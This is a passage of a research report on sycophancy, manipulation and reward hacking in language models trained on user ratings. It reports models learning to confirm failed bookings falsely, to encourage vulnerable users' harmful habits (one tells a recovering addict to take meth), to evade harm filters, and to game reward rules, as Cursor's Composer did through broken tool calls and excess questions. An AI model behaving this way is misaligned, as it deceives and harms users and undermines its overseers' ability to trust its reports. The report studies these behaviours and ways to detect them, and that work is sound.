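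### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They took questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a correct answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each request, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of requests, with similar results for all three reward models.

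The reward models thus favoured the correction on most requests. Some of the gap may also reflect style, since an answer written to support the user may sound more encouraging, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Not every request contained a false belief; one asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

To check whether the gap predicts behaviour, Shapira and colleagues had a Llama 3 model write several answers to each request and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on requests where the gap favoured agreement and less common on the others. This was partly expected, because they had measured the gap with the same reward model, though on answers from a different language model. A version of the Llama model trained with RLHF also agreed with users more often than the version from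 before that training, but this compares only two models.

A larger comparison suggests that ratings are often not the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released the model from each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer under pushback, echoed the user's opinions, and validated people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already abandoned correct answers 51% to 61% of the time. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons (by 4.2 percentage points on average), lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

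One of the largest increases came after preference training. OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions 82% of the time at the end of that stage, and 93.5% of the time after a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

These results are consistent with the covariance formula, which predicts an increase only where the reward favours agreement. The three models learned from published datasets, so the results provide little evidence about ratings from people who judge answers to their own questions. Given these results, a developer should probably measure sycophancy before the first round of training on user ratings, because the model may already be sycophantic.

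### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that keeps the model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. Among all models that meet this condition, exactly one is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. The developer can obtain it by training on a corrected reward. When the request contains a false belief, this is

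$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y)$$

and otherwise the reward stays as it was. The penalty is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over its corrections.

In the example where agreeing always earns 1 extra point, a penalty of 1 keeps agreement at 30%. If half of the agreeing answers earned 2 extra points and the other half none, the mean advantage would still be 1, but the penalty would have to be 1.43 with β = 1 and 1.66 with β = 0.5, because training favours the highest-scoring agreeing answers. Subtracting only the mean advantage would therefore correct too little.

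The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer to a request by the same amount and does not change the reward of corrections. Training can therefore still teach the model which corrections users find clearer or more polite. Computing a separate penalty for every request would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all requests that contain a false belief. This stops average agreement across those requests from rising, although agreement may still increase on some of them.

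The penalty is meant only to keep the fine-tuned model from abandoning correct answers under pushback more often than the reference model does. If the reference model already abandons half of them, the penalty would leave that rate unchanged. Lowering the rate would take a larger penalty or better data in the earlier stages of training.

#### Detecting agreement and false beliefs

The developer needs a detector that recognises agreement in any wording. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations). All three make mistakes, especially when an answer endorses a belief by leaving out the facts against it. Training may then favour whatever forms of agreement the detector misses.

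Establishing which beliefs are false is harder. If the tenant writes that two weeks' notice is enough, the developer would need to see her lease to know whether to penalise an answer that agrees. A developer could apply the penalty only where the correct answer is known and hope that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

Shapira and colleagues proved their result but didn't train a model with the penalty. They say Papadatos and Freedman validated the single-λ version, but this overstates what Papadatos and Freedman's experiment tested. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward. They chose the multiple so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did. A chatbot then wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, after the user said whether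 they liked the poem.

As the number of candidate comments grew, the comments picked by the ordinary reward followed the user's opinion more closely, while those picked by the corrected reward followed it less. But the experiment did not change the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot could not learn to give answers that fool the probe. The experiment also involved no false beliefs, since the quality of a poem is largely a matter of taste.

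### Does a penalty suppress warranted agreement?

The penalty is meant to apply only to false beliefs, but a developer who mistakes a true belief for a false one would also penalize agreement with users who are right. In an invented example, a user is right, 90% of answers agree with the user, and the reward is otherwise the same for agreeing and disagreeing answers. If the developer wrongly applies a penalty of 1 point, agreement falls to 77% with β = 1 and 55% with β = 0.5.

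Even perfect detection might not be enough. The proof treats each request separately, so it assumes that training can change the answers to mistaken users without affecting anyone else. A real model uses the same weights for everyone, so training it to resist mistaken users may also make it resist users who are right.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for this problem, using four sets of questions. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then used DPO to train each model to keep its correct answers under pressure.

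For Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, this training cut unsupported answer changes by 33 percentage points but also cut justified corrections by 54 points. On questions about obscure people and works, the same model made 42 points fewer unsupported changes and 10 points more justified corrections. Training made the two Llama models and Gemma yield less on all four datasets, 12 combinations in total. In nine of these, the models also became less responsive to evidence given as a reference note, the user's own claim, or both, though some of the declines were only a few points. Qwen3, which had yielded least before training, yielded more often on all four datasets afterwards.

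Ma and colleagues also trained the models on both skills together, using examples of keeping correct answers and of accepting evidence. In seven of the 16 combinations, the two skills still did not improve together. Inside the models, they found that many of the same components produced both kinds of change, which may explain why suppressing only one is difficult. They did not test a reward penalty, but since their pressure examples contained only mistaken users, a penalty confined to false beliefs could have similar side effects.

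*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on examples in which it confirmed users' correct answers to greatest common divisor problems. The model then confirmed wrong answers as well. Fine-tuning on user ratings might therefore make a model more sycophantic even if users rewarded agreement only when it was justified.

Some methods do better at keeping warranted agreement. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had first answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer to each. After training with the paper's method, SMART, Mistral accepted the suggestion 65% of the time, Llama 2 did so 72% of the time and Qwen 80%. Asking Llama 2 to reason step by step instead gave a rate of 75%, but that approach was poor at resisting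 wrong suggestions. A useful test of any remedy for sycophancy therefore includes users who are right as well as users who are wrong, because a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score if the users were always wrong.

### Synthetic data and other alternatives

A developer can also write training examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's opinion, instead of changing the reward. Papadatos and Freedman describe an early test by Wei and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on questions about language technology. Sycophancy fell by 20% on average on a benchmark covering the same subject, but did not improve on benchmarks about politics and philosophy. This approach doesn't need a detector or a reward model, but the developer has to write examples for every subject where sycophancy matters. It also may not preserve warranted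 agreement. Ma and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they ran supervised fine-tuning in this style on the better answers from their DPO pairs.

The examples can at least include users who are right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) turns each trivia fact into two preference pairs for DPO, one in which the user proposes a wrong answer and the better reply corrects it, and one in which the user proposes the right answer and the better reply agrees. Including both keeps the model from learning to disagree with everyone, which would fit the examples if they contained only mistaken users.

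Sycophancy can also arise from patterns across a preference dataset, even when no single example would produce it, so checking individual answers may miss the cause. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address this by finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy. During DPO, they add a penalty that grows with how much this direction influences the model's preference between two answers. The model can still represent that an answer agrees with the user, but training discourages it from ranking the answer higher for that reason.

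Fel and colleagues report that this method made models with 7 to 32 billion parameters less sycophantic without changing the preference data or harming their general capabilities. Methods that changed only the data or the loss failed. Because the method requires access to activations during training, a company that fine-tunes a model through another provider's interface generally can't use it.

To reduce emotional mirroring, *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes penalizing an answer only when its sentiment resembles the user's beyond a set threshold. Below the threshold there is no penalty to reduce, so the model has no incentive to become too cold. The paper presents its settings as a theoretical starting point.

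The easiest alternative is an instruction in the system prompt. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is worse, the average score was 2.21 without an instruction. Telling the model to put truth before agreement and to challenge false premises lowered the score to 1.16. A longer procedure that required the model to check the facts and decide on its stance before answering lowered it to 1.42.

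The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the eight versions. Keough compared its scores with ratings from five people, including himself and three family members, but he treats those ratings only as a consistency check. The study measured only resistance to prompts that invited sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether the instruction made the models reject correct claims. An instruction leaves the reward unchanged, so the next round of training may still push the model towards agreement.

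## Stopping the model from gaming the people who rate it

A penalty on agreement deals with one behaviour the developer already knows about. But training on ratings favours any behaviour that earns good ones, including behaviour nobody thought to penalise, such as the booking assistant's false confirmations. The main evidence on how models game ratings still comes from the experiments that produced that assistant.

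### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, in repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then ran one pass of KTO with β = 0.1 to produce the next model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 opening situations, so no situation came up twice in a run and the model could not succeed by memorising answers.

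Training continued until the average rating levelled off. Williams and colleagues then examined the version with the highest average, because a company would probably release that one.

| Setting | What the user wanted | Why the ratings misled | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | The user liked approval | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
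| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | The user could not see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if it had not tried |
| Risky choices | Advice on whether to try something harmful | Users who tried it were pleased in the short term | To play down the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A view on a political topic | The user liked agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

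The original model rarely behaved this way, though it gave some bad advice on risky choices and often agreed with users' political views. Within a few rounds of training, the harmful behaviour was common, and it became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery was considering selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets, and the trained model called her plan clever. KTO only reinforced random variations in the model's own answers that earned higher ratings, and had no special means of searching for harmful ones.

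The behaviour also spread beyond the training tasks. A model trained only on risky choices consistently lied about bookings when tested on them. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned behaviour similar to Llama's. Fine-tuning only on the highest-rated conversations, instead of using KTO, gave similar results, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably. The behaviour therefore seems to come more from the ratings than from KTO.

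### Why training singles out vulnerable users

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so Williams and colleagues also trained on a mixture of users. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to encouragement, while the others preferred responsible advice. The model received notes about each user, as a chatbot with memory might. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

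Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else responsibly. The researchers also took a model trained with 10% vulnerable users and compared its answers to the same man when it had different notes about him. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take some meth. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it suggested exercise and offered to help him plan the week.

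Suppose that vulnerable users rate responsible advice 4 out of 10 and encouragement 9, while other users rate responsible advice 8 and encouragement 2. A model then gets the highest ratings by encouraging vulnerable users and giving everyone else responsible advice.

| What the model does | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone responsibly | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
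| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Treating the two groups differently gives the highest average. Each vulnerable user's rating rises by 5 points, which would put many of these conversations among the positive examples for the next round. The average rises by only 0.10, so a company that watched the average might mistake this for a small improvement.

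*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, a blog post about the experiments, argues that the number of misleading ratings probably matters more than their share. If a product received a million rated conversations and 2% had misleading ratings, that would still supply 20,000 examples.

The model also has to recognise whom to target. In the invented example, let $q$ be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given what the model can see. Encouragement earns more than responsible advice on average when

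$$9q + 2(1-q) > 4q + 8(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the probability that far. A note that calls someone gullible could be such a cue. A slightly anxious message probably couldn't.

Williams and colleagues tested other cues in populations where half the users were vulnerable. The model didn't need notes about gullibility if the user's message made the difference fairly clear. When the message contained little evidence, the model distinguished the groups poorly after one message but easily after a second turn. If the opening messages were identical and only the later conversation could reveal the difference, the model gave harmful answers to 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others. It even learned to encourage users who liked red and responsibly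 advise those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it learned to use the notes about gullibility.

The colour test shows that the cue can be unrelated to vulnerability, which makes it hard for an auditor to guess. But these tests do not show that a faint cue would be enough when only 2% of users are vulnerable. If half the users were vulnerable, a cue in the invented example would need to be only 1.2 times as common among them.

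Paid annotators are harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### What safety data and filters achieved

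The first defence was to mix general safety examples into every round of training. Williams and colleagues took these examples from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and tried mixtures with up to 75% safety examples. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the added examples did little to stop it in the therapy setting. They may have had so little effect because general safety examples rarely resemble the situations that earned the model its rewards. For instance, an example of refusing to help with a burglary doesn't teach the model to admit that a booking has failed.

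The second defence was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and flagged harmful ones. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, with flagged conversations discarded;
- a set of written principles to judge by, again with flagged conversations discarded;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with every conversation above 2 discarded;
- the general instruction again, but with flagged conversations used as negative examples.

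Filtering often reduced harm and worked somewhat better than adding safety data. No version was best in all settings, and the benefits of the finer harm score and negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of their plans instead. After a booking failed, it might ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who is talked out of a trip may never find out that the booking failed, as they eventually would after a false confirmation. Much of this steering got past the filter, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

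The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking and risky choices, it missed subtle steering, so many problematic conversations remained in the training data. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful answers. *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs* suggests that the model extrapolated from the milder examples that remained, though the researchers did not test this directly. If users prefer slight sympathy for gambling to none, and stronger sympathy to slight, training pushes the model towards encouraging gambling, even when every example is acceptable on its own. Negative examples should have shown the model where to stop, so it is puzzling that the version trained with them was not clearly better.

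Filtering did give a useful warning sign, because a large share of the trained models' conversations failed the filter in most settings. A developer who discards flagged conversations without counting them could miss a rise in their number.

### Why the safety tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. The first checked whether a model changed its quiz answers to suit the user's stated view. The second checked whether it praised an argument or poem more when the user said they liked or had written it. The third counted toxic completions of unfinished sentences. The scores often changed little, even when all users in training had rewarded harmful answers. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. The risky-choices model became less sycophantic on the tests as its advice became more harmful.

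The quiz questions in these tests include neither the notes nor the situations that triggered the harmful behaviour, such as a failed booking or a user who depends on the chatbot. Adding safety data made the therapy model score as even safer on the tests but left its harmful behaviour largely intact. A developer could easily conclude from the scores that the defence had worked.

In the comments on the blog post, a reader asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included the vulnerable users' notes. The researchers expected much worse scores but had not yet run this test. They also thought a company could afford to test its model periodically with every user's stored memory, though this would probably catch only some of the harm.

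Reading the model's reasoning was not a dependable check either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually described harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, sometimes reasoning that the doctors were wrong. It occasionally wrote about exploiting the user, but a monitor that looked only for such admissions would miss most of the harmful answers. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer.

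### How much do simulated users prove?

The experimental setup determined what the simulated users preferred. For example, the instructions for rating an answer about overspending stated that a vulnerable user wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending. The booking tool always failed, and people who made risky choices had a good experience afterwards. The experiments therefore show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real users give them.

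Williams and colleagues respond that the exact number matters less given the 2% result, because a small minority is enough. This is reasonable, since real people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their behaviour. But the argument still depends on a product having enough such users and clear enough cues to identify them. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This overlap justifies caution, though it doesn't show that the training caused those cases.

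Repeating the experiments with real users would be expensive and would expose people to harmful advice. *CogManip* (2026), a later test of manipulation in longer conversations, also simulated the user with a language model to avoid manipulating real people.

The closest independent follow-up appears to be *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people who chose between two versions of each text, and training reinforced the majority's choice. Some runs also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the texts for deception and other harmful content.

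Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour. The share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%, or to 4.8% with the audience's comments. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 6.6%, or to 5.5% with the comments. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose in both models but stayed below 3%. The headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation therefore describes one model's increase from a very low starting point.

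El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so what appealed to simulated buyers also appealed to real ones. Dishonesty cannot explain much of this preference, because the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The study supports the claim that training on an audience's approval can make a model less honest, but it did not test whether a model would single out a vulnerable minority.

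### Cursor's loop with real users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed public account of a fast training loop with real users. It describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning (RL) on users' reactions. Composer reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands.

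Each round begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and runs a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark. If it finds no significant decline, it deploys the new version. A round takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in one day. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

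They report an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stayed in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post doesn't give starting rates, the number of users or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the gains are. Kept edits and complaints are also the kind of reaction the loop learns from, so the gains may partly come from the model gaming its ratings.

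#### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Composer learned to make broken tool calls when it was likely to fail at a task. A tool call is a request to run a program, for instance to read a file, and it fails if the model writes it incorrectly. Cursor originally left examples with broken calls out of training, so making one let Composer avoid a negative reward.

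In a made-up scoring scheme, a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores an average of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.6. A broken call is discarded and scores 0, so it beats an honest attempt on this task and on any other with a success rate below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as negative examples. Under the made-up scheme, a broken call would then score −1, which is never better than the average for an honest attempt.

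In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but its reward function never discouraged further questions. Without a correction, the model would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it does not explain exactly how. The booking model that talked people out of their trips had similarly learned to avoid an outcome that might bring a bad rating.

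#### What Cursor has said since

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (dated 18 May by The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026) reports further cases of reward hacking, this time in artificial training tasks. In some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring agents. The post doesn't mention the live loop, so it is unclear whether Composer 2.5 went through it.

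In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, gave another reason to train on real use. He said the model can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one and tries tricks in the artificial one to get a better reward. If so, testing a new version in an artificial environment may also give a misleading picture of how it will behave with users.

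Outsiders have trouble checking Cursor's results because they lack its users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) imitated the company's earlier training loop for code completion, which learned from whether programmers accepted a suggestion. The team had too few real users, so it used DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate the suggestions instead. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model. But this score also came from an AI judge, so the small model may have learned to write suggestions that the judge rates highly without becoming more useful to programmers.

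### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in a live loop, but they argue it is harder to hide there. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to do and react badly when the model fails them. Each attempted hack therefore serves as a bug report that helps the company improve its training.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, makes the related argument that a reward model can be exploited, while users' own signals directly reflect what they want. In a live test, training on those signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a reward model. But a system can raise watch time by exploiting people's habits, so this result doesn't show that users were better off.

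Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users really want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues mention. The two disclosed hacks only partly support the argument. Both exploited the company's rules for turning interactions into rewards. Cursor says its own monitoring, not complaints, caught the excess questions, and it doesn't explain how it found the broken tool calls.

Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that real users will not expose cheating that they cannot see or that they welcome. A user who receives a false booking confirmation is pleased at first, and a gambler who wants encouragement may stay pleased for a long time. In the invented example with 2% vulnerable users, satisfaction rises slightly.

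These simulated conversations ended after one or two turns, before anyone could arrive at a hotel and find no reservation. A real company would eventually hear from some of those travellers, so the experiment leaves out a source of correction that Cursor's argument relies on. But a late complaint helps only if the company connects it to the original answer. Composer's users typically react within an hour, whereas a traveller might not complain for a week. A loop that produced a new version every five hours could go through 33 versions in that time.

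Who is right therefore depends largely on how soon users discover a failure. Cursor's argument is strong for code that crashes at once, but weaker for a security flaw that nobody notices for months. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents work for hours between user reactions, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result. However, users will still be able to judge only what they can check.

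#### Malicious ratings

The argument also depends on users rating in good faith. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that people with no special access to a model can spread false information to its other users by rating its answers, and that a small amount of malicious feedback is enough. Williams and colleagues also list deliberate steering as one reason ratings may reward harmful behaviour. Reasonable precautions include limiting any one account's influence on training, looking for unusual agreement between accounts, and checking factual claims independently before reinforcing them. A small number of ratings barely changes average satisfaction, so that measure is unlikely to reveal the problem.

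### Warning signs

Reading a random sample of conversations can miss targeted harm. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of theirs. A sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but a single conversation would rarely reveal a pattern.

A more direct test is to send the same request many times, changing only the notes about the user. The notes should include real users' memories, used with permission, because the model may respond to a detail as irrelevant as a favourite colour. Auditors should also create situations in which cheating would be rewarded, for instance by making a tool fail. The table lists signs of gaming inferred from the cases above and from Meta's chatbot, which learned to say goodbye too often. Auditors can start with this list, but it has not been tested.

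| Kind of gaming | Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | Ratings rise but the number of completed tasks does not | Compare the model's claims with tool logs |
| Talking users out of a task | More users drop their request after a tool fails | Make tools fail in tests and read the model's next message |
| Targeting vulnerable users | The same request gets different advice depending on the notes | Compare answers with only the notes changed |
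| Encouraging harmful choices | The filter flags more conversations from round to round | Have outsiders read the highest-rated conversations, including flagged ones |
| Avoiding work that could be scored badly | More questions and fewer edits, though requests have not changed | Test the model on clear requests that need no questions |
| Exploiting gaps in the scoring rules | More invalid or discarded examples, especially on hard tasks | Count discarded examples and review how the rules treat them |
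| Charming users | Farewells, praise or exclamation marks become more frequent | Track such phrases and check whether they fit the conversation |
| Cheating in artificial tasks | Test scores rise but results with real users do not | Read the steps the model took, not just its final answer |
| Malicious ratings | A few accounts, or a sudden burst of ratings, favour the same claim | Check the claim independently and retrain without those ratings |

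## Recognising errors and opinions that reinforce themselves

When a feedback loop produces a new model every few hours, a slight bias has many chances to grow, because each round usually starts from the previous round's model.

### How small biases add up

In the earlier invented example, where agreeing with a false claim earned 1 extra reward point, one round at β = 1 raised agreement from 30% to 54%. A second round, which used the new model as its reference, raised it to 76%. If the reward gap stays the same, a third round raises it to 90%.

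Each round multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor. If $p_t$ is the share of agreeing answers after $t$ rounds and $\Delta$ is the reward gap, then

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{t\Delta/\beta}$$

so $t$ rounds at a given β have the same effect as one round at β/$t$. Ten cautious rounds at β = 1 change the model as much as one aggressive round at β = 0.1. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at first would agree more than half the time after five rounds.

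*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relationship for a loop without a reward model. Users pick their favourite from several outputs, and the next model trains only on the picks. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF from the first model with β = 1/$t$.

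If the developer keeps the original model as the reference in every round and the reward doesn't change, agreement stays at 54% no matter how many rounds follow. But β then limits everything the model can learn from users over its lifetime, including useful things.

The usual check on an update can miss the build-up. The table shows the KL divergence in the example, measured from the previous version and from the original.

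| Round | Agreement | KL divergence from the previous version | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.06 | 0.78 |

A developer who looked only at the size of each update would think the model was settling down.

### Does fresh feedback correct the reward model?

New rounds can also help, because they bring new ratings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that when a model trains against a fixed reward model, without new ratings, its score keeps rising, but people's real opinion of its answers improves for a while and then often gets worse. In theory, a company can prevent this by collecting reactions to the current answers and retraining the reward model on them.

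*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, using a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, this reward model compared pairs of the current language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. A much smaller reward model learned from those comparisons, and the language model was then trained to score highly on the smaller one.

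The most reliable approach was to train the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the language model each round from the version without RLHF. In the first round, the stand-in raters' score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

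Runs that continued from the latest model over-optimised again in the second round, and their average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that used the same sampling of old and new comparisons but restarted the language model improved every time. Starting from a point between the old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. It therefore seems safer to keep old comparisons in the training data and restart the model than to continue training the latest one.

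These results apply to mistakes the reward model makes about its raters. Wolf and colleagues treated the stand-in raters as correct by definition, and the raters' preferences never changed. If real users prefer responses that agree with them, training on more of their ratings will make the reward model predict that preference more accurately.

### Answers nobody sees

Users can rate only the answers they are shown. Training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero however good it is. When ratings are limited, a rare answer is unlikely to be shown and rated, so training is unlikely to make it more common even if it is good.

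Suppose the best reply to a question about notice periods first asks which country the tenant lives in, but the model does this only once in 5,000 answers. If the company collects 1,000 rated answers to such questions in a round, there is an 82% chance that none of them is the best reply. Training then raises the probability of the answers that users rated well, which leaves less probability for the best reply if it was not collected.

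Researchers have studied this problem for longer in recommender systems, where people can click only on what the system displays. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who saw 5 of 100 items at each step. The user was more likely to click on items that interested them more, and clicking or not clicking on an item slightly shifted their interest in it, so their interest could reinforce itself.

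They compared five ways of choosing the items. The user's interests became extreme fastest when the system picked the items whose appeal was growing quickest, which also gets the most clicks in the long run. Showing the user's current favourites was next fastest, followed by two standard algorithms that mix favourites with less familiar items, and then random selection. With every method except random selection, the system was soon showing mostly the same five items.

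#### Exploration and its cost

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items that the system would not normally choose. In the simulation, a little randomness made matters worse, because it helped the system find items whose appeal grew even faster. More randomness slowed the process, but with a fixed set of items, even purely random selection did not stop it.

Adding new items helped more. When the set of items kept growing, random selection and one of the two standard algorithms no longer pushed interests to extremes. The other algorithm needed faster growth, and the two methods given the user's exact interests still pushed them to extremes at every growth rate tested. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend continuous exploration and a steady supply of new items. For a chatbot, the new items could be answers written by experts or by a different model.

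They did not measure how much exploration harms users. If, hypothetically, a chatbot's usual answers satisfied 90% of users and its exploratory answers satisfied 70%, making 5% of answers exploratory would lower overall satisfaction to 89%, or 10,000 more disappointing answers per million. That may be acceptable for the tone of an email but not for a drug dose. For questions about doses, a company should have experts judge unusual answers before any user sees them.

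The simulation also assumes that interests reinforce themselves. Studies of real recommender systems differ on how often this happens, and some have found no narrowing.

### When users learn their opinions back from the model

A chatbot can also change what its users believe, and those users then rate its next answers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this can entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user collects noisy evidence and tells an AI their current estimate. The AI combines all the estimates and reports the result, and the users then adjust their estimates.

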